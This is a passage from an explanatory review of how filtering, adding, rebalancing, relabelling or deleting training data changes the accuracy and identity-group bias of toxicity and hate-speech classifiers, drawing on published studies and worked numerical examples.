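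To look for this in the larger models, the researchers recorded the activity of 384 attention heads, the small units that pass information between words, on 8,960 labelled texts from ToxiGen. For each head, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that separates toxic texts from harmless ones using only that head's activity. The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the one trained with none. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. The gain was small, but the number of heads with highly accurate probes also rose.

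With four worked examples in the prompt, Li and colleagues' models also got steadily better at judging whether a ToxiGen text was toxic. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, found that filtering had almost no effect on ToxiGen performance after fine-tuning. Toxic pretraining text may matter more for a model that gets only a prompt than for one fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples.

4chan adds mostly abuse, while C4 supplies the neutral discussion in every mixture. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about removing abusive mentions from pretraining text but almost none about removing neutral ones. The models with 4chan posts were also trained on up to 5.6 billion more tokens, though tests of general knowledge at equal amounts of text showed only small differences.

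Li and colleagues mainly wanted to make models less toxic. They used steering, which finds the direction in the 30 most useful attention heads that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the model's activity towards the harmless side as it writes. They scored the output with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. One set of prompts came from ToxiGen and the other from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to produce toxic continuations. They also measured the loss on ordinary web text to see how much steering harmed the model in general.

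| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

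The 4chan model was more toxic before steering, but steering reduced its toxicity much more. The lowest figures, 2.6 and 7.1, come with a large increase in loss, so rows with similar losses make a fairer comparison. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the C4 model on both sets of prompts. With medium steering, it had about the same loss as the strongly steered C4 model and was far less toxic on the ToxiGen prompts, but slightly more toxic on the others.

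The benefit peaked at 10%. With more 4chan posts, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the steered C4 model. The best proportion probably depends on the size of the model and its training set, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

### Why developers still filter

Filtering pretraining data makes the text a model generates less toxic. When Welbl and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, at least one was toxic 44% of the time with the model trained on unfiltered data and 17% of the time with the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. Longpre and colleagues found that their strictest C4 filter roughly halved toxic output on average. Steering might reduce toxicity more, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without steering, and without steering the 4chan model was more toxic than the one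 trained on clean data.

Perspective was used both to filter the training data and to score the models' outputs in these experiments, which could exaggerate the benefit of filtering. Human raters in the study by Welbl and colleagues confirmed that toxicity had fallen, but they also found that most of the filtered models' highest-scoring outputs weren't toxic. Among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" was 4% for the unfiltered model and 30% for the most strictly filtered one. Once filtering has removed most real abuse, Perspective's existing false positives make up much of the remaining high-scoring text.

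Filtering can also reduce a model's social bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports experiments on small models whose training text was 3.4% toxic or hateful sentences. Dropping those sentences significantly reduced bias and slightly lowered general performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences, a kind of control that the detection experiments lack, lowered performance by as much but reduced bias less, so the toxic content was responsible for at least part of the bias.

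The same study tried the gentler alternative of having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely without changing their meaning. Performance rose slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewritten text carried over the larger model's own biases. Arnett and colleagues also propose rewriting the worst documents and adding warnings to mildly toxic ones. Either method would keep discussion of a group in the pretraining text, but rewriting would still remove the abusive wording that a classifier needs to recognise.

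The most successful use of filtering so far has targeted dangerous biology rather than identity. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon, about 8% of the pretraining text, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did poorly on tests of this subject, but filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about it.

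O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with toxicity, where filtered models have sometimes been easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They speculate that filtering works well against precise knowledge that only a few documents contain, and less well against general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on particular facts.

Detecting abuse depends on both kinds of learning, because a model needs facts to recognise a stereotype but hardly any to recognise a threat. A filter that removed every document explaining a stereotype could therefore damage a classifier in a way that a few thousand labelled comments might not repair. Such damage is unlikely for antisemitism, which histories, encyclopedias and news reports discuss at length. It is more plausible for a recent slur, or for a stereotype about a small group if the stereotype appears mainly on pages a toxicity filter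 would reject.

A developer might be able to supply such missing knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use information about the removed subject when the prompt included it, so explaining a stereotype there might help a model recognise it. But Chance and Chang found that definitions of reclaimed slurs changed models' explanations more than their decisions, so developers would need to test this remedy for each group.

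## What happens when neutral and abusive mentions are added

Developers can also correct skewed training data by adding text that mentions a group. Neutral mentions give a classifier examples of harmless uses of the group's name, and abusive mentions give it examples of attacks on the group. The effect depends on the kind, amount, and source of the added text.

### Balancing the Wikipedia comments

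Dixon and colleagues kept all 127,820 of their Wikipedia comments and added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles. The passages all contained identity terms that had appeared disproportionately in toxic comments. The researchers assumed that encyclopedia text is harmless, and when they had 1,000 examples labelled as a check, 99.5% were labelled harmless.

For each term, they added enough passages to bring its toxic share down to that of the whole dataset. If N is the number of comments, this requires:

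passages to add = N × (share of toxic comments with the term − share of all comments with the term)

For "gay", this gives 127,820 × (0.03 − 0.005), or about 3,200 passages. The published counts for nine skewed terms imply a total of about 4,900 passages, which is close to the actual number, considering how heavily those counts are rounded. So roughly two thirds of the added text probably contained the word "gay".

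Dixon and colleagues also balanced the data separately for texts of different lengths. They found this especially important because toxic comments tend to be short. If all the added passages were long, a classifier could learn that "gay" is harmless in long texts and still flag short comments like "I am a gay man".

As a control, they trained a classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages instead. They trained each version ten times.

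| Measure | Original comments | Random passages added | Balancing passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Summed gaps in false positive rates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Summed gaps in false negative rates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

The last two rows add up each term's difference from the overall error rate. Each difference can be at most 1, so the sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51 for a single model. The published sums are higher, probably because they pool all ten training runs. If so, the average difference in false positive rates fell from about 15 percentage points per term to about 10.

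The control showed that extra training data, even extra encyclopedia prose, didn't help unless the passages contained the skewed terms. It is unclear how much the matching by length contributed, because no version added the same terms without it.

Dixon and colleagues found that adding neutral mentions can reduce bias while hardly changing overall performance. They did not test whether deleting the comments containing "gay" would have done better or worse.

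### Easy and ordinary neutral mentions

The small logistic regression shows why the kind of neutral text matters. In the invented dataset, 300 of the 1,000 comments about the group are abusive. Adding 2,750 neutral mentions of the group would lower that share to 8%, the same as among the other comments.

| Mentions added | Score with hostile words | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 18% |
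| 2,750 harmless passages without hostile words | 56% | 3% |
| 2,750 harmless comments like the existing ones | 21% | 4% |
| 1,000 comments, 30% of them abusive | 56% | 18% |

Adding encyclopedia-like passages to the training data lowers the score the model gives to plain statements about the group. It doesn't help with harmless comments that quote or report abuse, which the model still flags at a threshold of 0.5. It also makes lowering the threshold less effective at catching abuse that contains no hostile words.

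A fifth of ordinary harmless comments contain hostile words, which lowers both scores. The model now flags no mentions, so it misses all 300 abusive ones. Its scores change just as they would if the developer had deleted four fifths of the abusive mentions at random. A base-rate correction can undo this change.

Both scores stay the same in the last row because this model has only two features to learn from. A larger classifier could use the extra examples to learn which phrases distinguish slander from a rebuttal.

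### Adding text to classifiers in use

Jigsaw used the balancing method to build the sixth version of Perspective's toxicity score, which Borkan and colleagues compared with the first. They measured BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless sentences about a group score higher than abusive sentences about others. On template sentences, it rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". The BNSP AUC, which would be lower if the classifier missed abuse aimed at these groups, stayed at 1.0 for all three terms.

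The words still raised the scores of harmless sentences. The average equality gap for harmless sentences with "gay" was 0.48 in the first version and 0.47 in the sixth, which means that in the sixth version a harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than one without it about 97% of the time. But the increase was now usually too small to raise the sentence's score above that of an abusive one.

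On real comments, most of the improvement was in those under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most text. Results for comments of all lengths changed much less. Results didn't improve for short comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text. This suggests that the added text caused the gains elsewhere, although the two versions may have differed in other ways.

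Twitter had less success with a similar method. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) audited the company's classifier for "marginal abuse", meaning insulting tweets that often don't break the site's rules. Twitter used the classifier to decide which tweets not to recommend.

About a quarter of the 514,658 training tweets were ones that the existing classifier had scored highly or that users were likely to report. Twitter sampled the rest according to how often people viewed them. In the first group, 30% of tweets were abusive, compared with 2% in the second. Sampling by score can reinforce a bias. If a classifier scores tweets containing a certain word too highly, the next training set will include more abusive tweets with that word than a random sample would.

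To find the affected words, Yee and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which tweets the classifier would wrongly flag. The strongest predictors included identity terms and reclaimed slurs, but also country names, politicians' names and words such as "racist", which people use when objecting to abuse. The researchers then added about 46,000 random tweets containing words from several of these categories. About 18% of these tweets were abusive, so the same sample supplied both abusive and non-abusive examples.

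The gap in BPSN AUC between the best and worst keywords shrank from 0.317 to 0.264, although BPSN AUC rose for some keywords and fell for others. The gap in BNSP AUC shrank from 0.110 to 0.098. Overall AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.961, which is within the margin of error.

Yee and colleagues could not explain why. The added tweets may have barely changed the balance for some words, since they were about twice as likely to be abusive as tweets in the original training set. But the researchers found no significant correlation between the abusive share of the added tweets and the change in BPSN AUC. With 33 keywords, seven of which had fewer than 200 test tweets, they could have missed a moderate relationship.

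### Rebalancing four kinds of comment

In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) changed the numbers of both abusive and neutral mentions. They divided reader comments from Civil Comments into four categories by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned an identity group. In the original data, 14.9% of the comments that mentioned a group were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. The rebalanced training set had 50,000 comments in each category, and some of these were machine-generated paraphrases of sentences the researchers had written.

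The table shows the results for a small neural network. The researchers' false negative rates make sense only as shares of all comments, so the last two rows show them divided by the share of comments in each category that are toxic. This estimates the proportion of toxic comments the network missed.

| Error | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged, group mentioned | 3% | 11% |
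| Harmless comments flagged, no group | 1% | 6% |
| Toxic comments missed, group mentioned | about 54% | about 34% |
| Toxic comments missed, no group | about 44% | about 29% |

Rebalancing made the network flag more comments of every kind, as expected from the change in base rate. When half of the training comments about groups are toxic, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of toxicity of only about 15%. For other comments, it corresponds to about 7%. Correcting the scores for the real base rates would probably have removed many of the new false positives.

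Reichert and colleagues report that the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82, while F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.75. The AUC figures closely match the average of recall and the share of harmless comments let through, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from yes-or-no decisions. An AUC calculated this way depends on the threshold, so the increase doesn't show that the network became better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones.

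The researchers also changed one category at a time, in steps of 10,000 comments. The AUC was lowest when the training data contained no toxic comments about groups, and it rose sharply as they added some. This is the closest the study comes to deleting only the abusive mentions, and the result fits the prediction that a classifier will then miss abuse. When they used fewer harmless comments about groups, the gap in false positive rates between comments that mention a group and those that don't widened slightly, as the mechanism also predicts.

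The last test used 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mentioned an identity group. If all were harmless, Perspective wrongly flagged 10.3% of them and the rebalanced network 6.9%. Perspective's errors included a tweet remembering Jewish victims of the Holocaust, and the network's included greetings for Ramadan and a Jewish holiday. Reichert and colleagues blame a shortage of training examples about religion and sexuality, and note that their paraphrases covered few positive contexts. Because the set had no abusive tweets, the test can't show whether the network had lower recall than Perspective.

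### Edited pairs can increase false positives

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found that training a classifier on pairs of almost identical texts with different labels can make it more likely to flag harmless uses of identity terms, even though such pairs seem ideal for teaching context. Annotators create the pairs by changing as few words as possible to make a hateful text harmless, or the reverse.

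The researchers fine-tuned BERT on original texts alone and on a mixture of original and edited texts. Edited texts made up about half of the hate speech mixture and a quarter of the sexism mixture, where all the edited texts were harmless. They tested the classifiers on HateCheck and on posts from other datasets that contained identity or gender terms. Each cell gives the error rate after training without edited texts, then with them.

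| Task and test | Harmless texts flagged | Abusive texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism, posts with gender terms | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck sentences about women | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

The annotators' choice of which words to change helps explain these results. Suppose they edit "Women are terrible drivers" to "Teenagers are terrible drivers" and label the new sentence "not sexist". The two texts differ only in the group, so training raises the weight of "women". If they write "Women are excellent drivers" instead, training raises the weight of "terrible". In the small regression, changing the group raises b and changing the hostile word raises c.

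Sen and colleagues compared these kinds of edit and found that classifiers trained on edits to identity or gender terms tended to have the highest false positive rates, most clearly on HateCheck. Training on a mixture of edits reduced false positives. In the hate speech data, 55% of the edits changed words expressing emotion, which may be why the hate speech classifier improved on HateCheck. It learned to classify sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful.

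The edited pairs also reduced missed abuse. In three of the four tests, this reduction was larger than any rise in false positives. In the fourth, sexism on HateCheck, the two changes were about equal. A higher threshold might have kept some of the benefit with fewer false positives, but the study doesn't report the AUC figures needed to tell.

### Swapping one group's name for another

Swapping names while keeping the label avoids this problem in principle. If the training data contain the same sentence about Moroccans and about Germans with the same label, the name doesn't help predict the label. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues tried four ways of making such swaps in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025). They produced about 15,000 to 49,000 new versions of 2,649 Dutch posts and used them to further fine-tune a Dutch BERT model.

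They then tested the classifiers on short template sentences, such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by a group's name. A gap of 0 means the classification never depended on which group was named.

| Training data | Gap, harmless templates | Gap, toxic templates | Recall, offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.11 | 91% |
| With swaps, range across methods | 0.001–0.011 | 0.20–0.32 | 80–81% |

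Swapping almost eliminated the differences on harmless sentences but increased them on toxic ones. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise. Some were ungrammatical, and one method turned a post about coming out as a woman into one about coming out as "young". A swap can also make a stereotype meaningless while the sentence is still labeled hateful.

The fall in recall suggests that the gap on harmless templates may instead have disappeared because the classifier flags fewer texts overall, and so lets through nearly all of these templates, whichever group they name. Such a classifier may also start missing toxic templates about some groups but not others. In a test with only harmless sentences, the swaps would have looked like a complete success.

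### Generated examples

Language models can generate new mentions when real ones are scarce. In *Reducing Unintended Identity Bias in Russian Hate Speech Detection*, Zueva, Kabirova and Kalaidin (2020) used 100,000 comments from a Russian social network, 80,000 of them for training. They had a language model generate texts, each starting from one word on a list of 214 identity terms and related words. They assumed these texts were harmless because the model was trained on news, fairy tales and classic literature, and added 25,000 of them to the training set.

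On the study's own test data, adding the generated texts raised a summary of the group AUCs from 0.60 to 0.65 and F1 from 0.71 to 0.74. Replacing identity terms with a placeholder half the time during training raised the group measure only to 0.61 and lowered F1 to 0.65. Using both methods together raised the group measure to 0.67 and F1 to 0.76. The study had no control with 25,000 generated texts on other subjects, so some of the improvement may have come simply from having more data.

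*A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) found that adding text generated by a language model was less effective than making simple changes to existing texts. Combining the two could make classifiers more robust, especially for groups with few examples. Telling the model which group to write about produced more realistic texts with more accurate labels, but this did not directly lead to better classifiers.

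Zhang and colleagues' 67,452 training texts included equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for every group, up to 1,000 of each. Six automated judges voted on the labels, and a majority of human annotators agreed with the result 87% of the time.

A small language model had performed poorly on 12 groups. Training it on about 2,000 texts about just one of these groups raised its F1 on that group from 28 to 56, on average across the 12. Training it on the full set, which was much larger, raised the average to 80.

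Comparing datasets of equal size better shows how much the other groups contribute. With 10,000 texts from one text-generating model, expanding from five groups to 34 raised average F1 by 6.7 points according to the paper's text, but by 2.3 points according to its table. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain.

Adding a few hundred texts can improve a classifier's performance on new targets. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 texts about six recent subjects of hate, including vaccines and face masks, and made half of them hateful. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on these texts raised its F1 from 61.0 to 76.7 on real posts about the same subjects. The study doesn't separate the effect of the hateful texts from that of the harmless ones.

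Generated data can also make a classifier worse on text it already handled well. Further training on the 67,452 texts raised an existing Twitter classifier's average F1 across four test sets from 78.5 to 79.0, but its F1 on the Davidson tweets fell from 90.8 to 84.6.

### Choosing what to add

A developer who adds text about a group should include both neutral and abusive mentions, because one-sided additions skew the scores just as one-sided deletions do. A simple way to start is to have people label a random sample of mentions of the group from the site where the classifier will run. This sample has the right base rate of abuse. If abuse is too rare there, the developer can add more of it and correct the scores afterwards.

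Neutral and abusive examples should come from the same sources and have similar lengths. Otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise the source. For example, a classifier trained with the encyclopedia passages that Dixon and colleagues added could learn that formal prose about gay people is acceptable without learning much about ordinary conversation.

For generated text, the model that wrote it counts as a source. Newer models often refuse to write hate speech. In Becker and colleagues' data, all 699 usable texts from GPT-4 were harmless, while 68% of those from a Mistral model were hateful. A classifier trained on this mixture could reduce its errors by learning to recognise Mistral's style. Taking equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts from each model would prevent this, but it would exclude models that write no hate speech.

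Automated labels also need a human check. In the same study, GPT-5-mini labeled as hateful 748 texts that people had judged harmless, and labeled as harmless 270 texts that people had judged hateful. Training on such labels would add false abusive mentions.

The neutral mentions should include hard cases such as reports of abuse, replies that quote a slander to reject it, and reclaimed slurs. Each hard case should have abusive counterparts with similar wording. If every training text that mentions the Holocaust is a commemoration, the classifier may fail to flag a text that mocks the victims.

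Finally, the developer should measure recall as well as false positives for each group, using real texts kept out of training. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) recommends checking harmless mentions for false positives and implicit hate for missed abuse, with separate error rates for each group where possible. With 300 abusive mentions of a group, a measured recall of 70% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Comparing recall before and after the addition, at the same false positive rate, helps distinguish better classification from a shift in the scores. A control that adds the same amount of unrelated text instead, as in the Wikipedia experiment, shows whether the mentions themselves made the difference.

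Adding more plain neutral mentions would probably do little for the four current models that Wang and Song audited, because those models already flag such sentences at similar rates for every group. Hy4, which missed the most hate against women, might benefit most from added text that contains ordinary expressions of contempt for women, but nobody has tested this.

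## When deleting selected examples helps

A developer can also correct a skew in the training data by deleting text. A deletion that leaves plenty of both abusive and neutral mentions of an identity group can improve accuracy on the texts a classifier handles worst. But removing hate against dominant groups improved results on only two of seven datasets.

### Balancing by subsampling

A developer can balance groups by subsampling, which means sorting the training texts by combination of label and group, then deleting texts at random from the larger combinations until each has as many texts as the smallest.

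| | Abusive | Neutral | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions, before | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Other comments, before | 100 | 800 | 11% |
| Mentions, after | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Other comments, after | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Before balancing, the group's name is about 38 times as common in abusive comments as in neutral ones. Afterwards it is equally common in both, so it no longer predicts the label. A classifier that ignored context and gave every mention the same score would have an average loss on mentions of at least 0.33 before balancing and 0.69 afterwards. Using context perfectly could therefore reduce the loss per mention by about twice as much after balancing.

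Balancing deletes 80 of the 90 abusive mentions. If the 90 were split evenly among 30 stereotypes, three mentions each, a random ten would cover only about nine of the stereotypes. Balancing also deletes 880 comments that don't mention the group and leaves a training set that is half abusive, so the developer has to correct the scores for the real base rate.

Reweighting achieves the same proportions without deleting anything. The developer makes each text in a small cell count for more, either by increasing its weight in the loss or by sampling it more often during training. In this example, each neutral mention would count nine times as much as an abusive one. The training set keeps all 90 abusive mentions, but the classifier still has only ten neutral ones to learn from.

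### Results on Civil Comments

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling with reweighting on a version of Civil Comments with 269,038 training comments. They grouped the comments by label and by whether each mentioned any of eight identities, such as female, Black or Muslim.

| | Toxic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
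| Mentions an identity | 17,784 | 90,337 |
| Mentions none | 12,731 | 148,186 |

Subsampling cuts every cell to 12,731 comments. That deletes 81% of the data, including 86% of the neutral mentions but only 28% of the toxic ones.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four cells. Accuracy in a toxic cell is the same as recall, while accuracy in a neutral cell is the share of harmless comments that the classifier does not flag. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

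| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Subsampled by label only | 51.2 ± 3.0 |
| Reweighted by label only | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| Subsampled by label and mention | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| Reweighted by label and mention | 72.0 ± 1.9 |

Deleting four fifths of the comments raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points, as much as reweighting did. Across the four datasets in the study, a pass through the data took about 5 minutes with deletion and 33 with reweighting.

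Some of this gain probably comes from higher toxicity scores for comments in general. Only 11% of the original comments are toxic, so a classifier trained on them is likely to do worst on toxic comments, and any method that makes it flag more comments will help. Reweighting by label alone, which ignores identity, produced more than half of the gain.

Subsampling by label alone kept 61,030 comments, more than the 50,924 kept by subsampling by label and mention, but scored 20 points lower. Deleting neutral comments at random until the two labels are equally common leaves about 11,600 neutral comments that mention an identity and all 17,784 toxic ones. Comments that mention an identity are then 61% toxic, compared with 40% of other comments, so an identity term is still evidence of toxicity. This imbalance can't fully explain the poor result, because reweighting by label produces the same proportions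 and reached 67.5%.

Even the better method balances identity mentions only in total, not for each identity. At the rates above, subsampling would raise the toxic share of comments about gay people from 28% to about 66%, compared with 50% for comments that mention no identity. The word "gay" would still predict toxicity, though less strongly than before.

The results also depend on group labels for a validation set, which Idrissi and colleagues used to choose the training settings. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10 points for subsampling and 17 for reweighting across the four datasets.

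### Why deletion can beat reweighting

A large network can memorise the ten neutral mentions in the invented example. Its loss on them is then close to zero, and multiplying it by nine leaves it close to zero, so the extra weight stops having any effect. Deleting 80 abusive mentions has a lasting effect because the network can no longer learn from those texts to rely on the name.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for training classifiers on data from several sources, cites a related proof by Chaudhuri and colleagues about classifiers that leave the widest possible gap between the two labels. Extreme examples determine where the boundary between the labels lies, and a large group usually has more of these examples than a small one, an advantage that subsampling removes.

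*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports similar results for models trained to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, where blond men are rare. A large model trained with subsampling had a 15.1% error rate on the worst cell, compared with 25.6% for a small model trained with reweighting. Making the reweighted model larger increased its error. For models too small to memorise their data, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) recommends reweighting because it uses every example.

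On Civil Comments, whether reweighting works seems to depend on the length of training. The best reweighted classifier of Idrissi and colleagues trained for only three passes over the data. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, trained for 20 passes and balanced the data by label alone. Their worst-group accuracy under reweighting collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. They suspect that the model overfits to the smallest cell. If the two labels are drawn equally often, the model would train on each toxic comment about 88 times over 20 passes and on each neutral one about 11 times.

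They got their best result, a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, by combining the two methods. They deleted neutral comments at random until there were three for every toxic one, then showed the model the toxic ones more often to balance the two classes. The deletions removed about 55% of the data but left roughly 35,000 neutral mentions of identities. The training settings differed from those of Idrissi and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are only loosely comparable.

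### Training on a third of the tweets

Other filters don't use identity to select examples. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 86,000 Founta tweets and on several subsets, each containing a third of them. One method, AFLite, deletes tweets that simple classifiers label correctly. Another sorts tweets by how the model's confidence in the correct label changes during training. Tweets are "hard" if that confidence stays low and "ambiguous" if it fluctuates.

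The researchers compared these filters with debiased training, which keeps every tweet. The main classifier trains alongside a simple one that learns to predict toxicity from swear words alone, and this encourages the main classifier to rely on other evidence. In a second version, the simple classifier also uses slurs and identity terms. The last two columns cover the 602 test tweets that contain a harmless identity term, and all figures are percentages.

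| Training | Accuracy | F1 | F1, identity terms | False positive rate, identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 94.2 | 92.3 | 89.8 | 10.2 |
| Debiased, swear words | 89.7 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 14.0 |
| Debiased, all listed words | 90.4 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 11.2 |
| Random third | 94.1 | 92.2 | 89.5 | 9.3 |
| AFLite third | 93.9 | 91.9 | 90.2 | 11.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 94.3 | 92.5 | 89.2 | 7.4 |
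| Hard third | 94.5 | 92.6 | 89.5 | 6.3 |
| Easy third | 94.0 | 91.9 | 86.8 | 5.9 |

Training on the hard third gave the best overall scores and cut false positives on tweets with identity terms by almost 40%. F1 on those tweets did not rise, so the classifier must also have missed slightly more abuse. The drop in false positives is small in absolute terms, at most 24 of the 602 tweets. Debiased training reduced false positives on tweets with swear words from 65% to about 44%, but it did not reduce them on tweets with identity terms, and it lowered overall F1.

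Training on a random third of the tweets worked almost as well as training on all of them, so a careful selection risked little. The correlation between harmless identity terms and toxicity was also weak in the full dataset, at 0.04. Keeping only the hard third reduced it to 0.01 and keeping only the easy third raised it to 0.08, yet both lowered the false positive rate. A weaker correlation in the data therefore doesn't reliably indicate a less biased classifier. When Ramponi and Tonelli kept only the most ambiguous third of posts from four platforms, average false positives rose.

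### Correcting a label or deleting the text

Correcting mislabelled texts is usually better than deleting them. Suppose 20 of the 90 mentions labelled abusive in the invented example are really neutral. Deleting them leaves 70 abusive and 10 neutral mentions, so 88% are abusive. Correcting their labels gives 70 abusive and 30 neutral mentions, which triples the number of neutral examples.

Zhou and colleagues tried correcting labels to address a related problem, classifiers' tendency to flag African American English. They took 8,260 tweets in this dialect that were labeled "toxic" and had GPT-3 rewrite them in the English typical of white users. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original's label. They changed 954 labels, or 12%.

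After retraining, the false positive rate on tweets in the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, compared with 13.7% for the hard third. The gap between the shares of tweets flagged for African American and white authors who had stated their race narrowed from 5.4 to 3.7 points, compared with 5.3 for the hard third. Overall F1 fell by less than a point, and some of that drop may reflect the same labelling errors in the test set.

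The researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with an average of 84% of them, so perhaps 150 of the 954 changes were wrong. They warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little African American English. Human reviewers could correct labels more reliably, especially if they speak the dialect.

### Tracing errors to particular examples

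A more precise approach is to find the training examples that cause errors on a group and delete only those. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, approximate a classifier's output on a test example z as a sum of contributions from its training examples:

log-odds of the correct label for z ≈ Σ τᵢ(z)

A negative τᵢ(z) means that training example i makes the classifier less likely to get z right. The method averages these contributions over the validation examples in each cell, then combines the averages, giving more weight to cells with higher loss. It deletes every training example whose combined contribution is negative. Estimating the contributions required training 100 models, each on half of the data.

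The main test used 50,000 celebrity photos labelled young or old. Young women and old men made up 40,000 of them, so gender was a misleading sign of age. A second test used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a misleading sign that the sentences contradict each other.

| Method | Photos deleted | Worst-group accuracy, photos | Worst-group accuracy, sentence pairs |
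|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 56.7% | 67.2% |
| Subsampling by group | 30,000 | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| Reweighting by group | 0 | 75.6% | 68.4% |
| Deleting traced examples | about 10,000 | 75.6% | 76.0% |

On the photos, tracing raised accuracy 7 points more than subsampling did, and it deleted only a third as many examples. Many of the worst examples were mislabeled, such as platinum blond hair marked as gray. Deleting a whole category also removes its useful examples, and accuracy reached only 68.4% when Jain and colleagues instead deleted five categories that contained many harmful examples, such as "young" people with "gray hair".

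That study did not test abusive text, and the closest evidence from hate speech involves correcting labels rather than deleting examples. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes work by Han and Tsvetkov, who traced a classifier's errors on veiled hate to influential training examples. Relabelling those examples significantly improved the classifier.

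Reducing the weight of harmful examples is a gentler option than deleting them. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a small change in each example's weight would affect the loss on the worst-served group, then adjusts the weights repeatedly. This raised worst-group accuracy by an average of one point over the best earlier method that used the same number of group labels.

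Deleting every example that an automatic search flags as mislabelled could remove examples that help correct a bias. If nine in ten mentions of a group are abusive, the search can mistake a correctly labelled neutral mention for an error. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) therefore uses a technique for detecting label errors to find examples that contradict a bias. On Civil Comments, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 14.8 points in a model that had already undergone another bias correction.

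### What has to remain

Whether a deletion helps depends largely on keeping enough abusive and neutral identity mentions to teach the classifier the difference. Subsampling Civil Comments left 12,731 of each, and worst-group accuracy rose. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) did the opposite, deleting the smaller group within each label. In Civil Comments, that leaves toxic comments that mention an identity and neutral comments that don't.

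A linear classifier trained on features from a pretrained language model had a worst-group accuracy of 18.6%. A method that gives more weight to whichever cell has the highest loss did little better, at 18.7%, because it can't add weight to a cell with no examples. The same features did better without any training on the one-sided data, reaching 33.1% when the researchers compared each comment with the names of the two labels.

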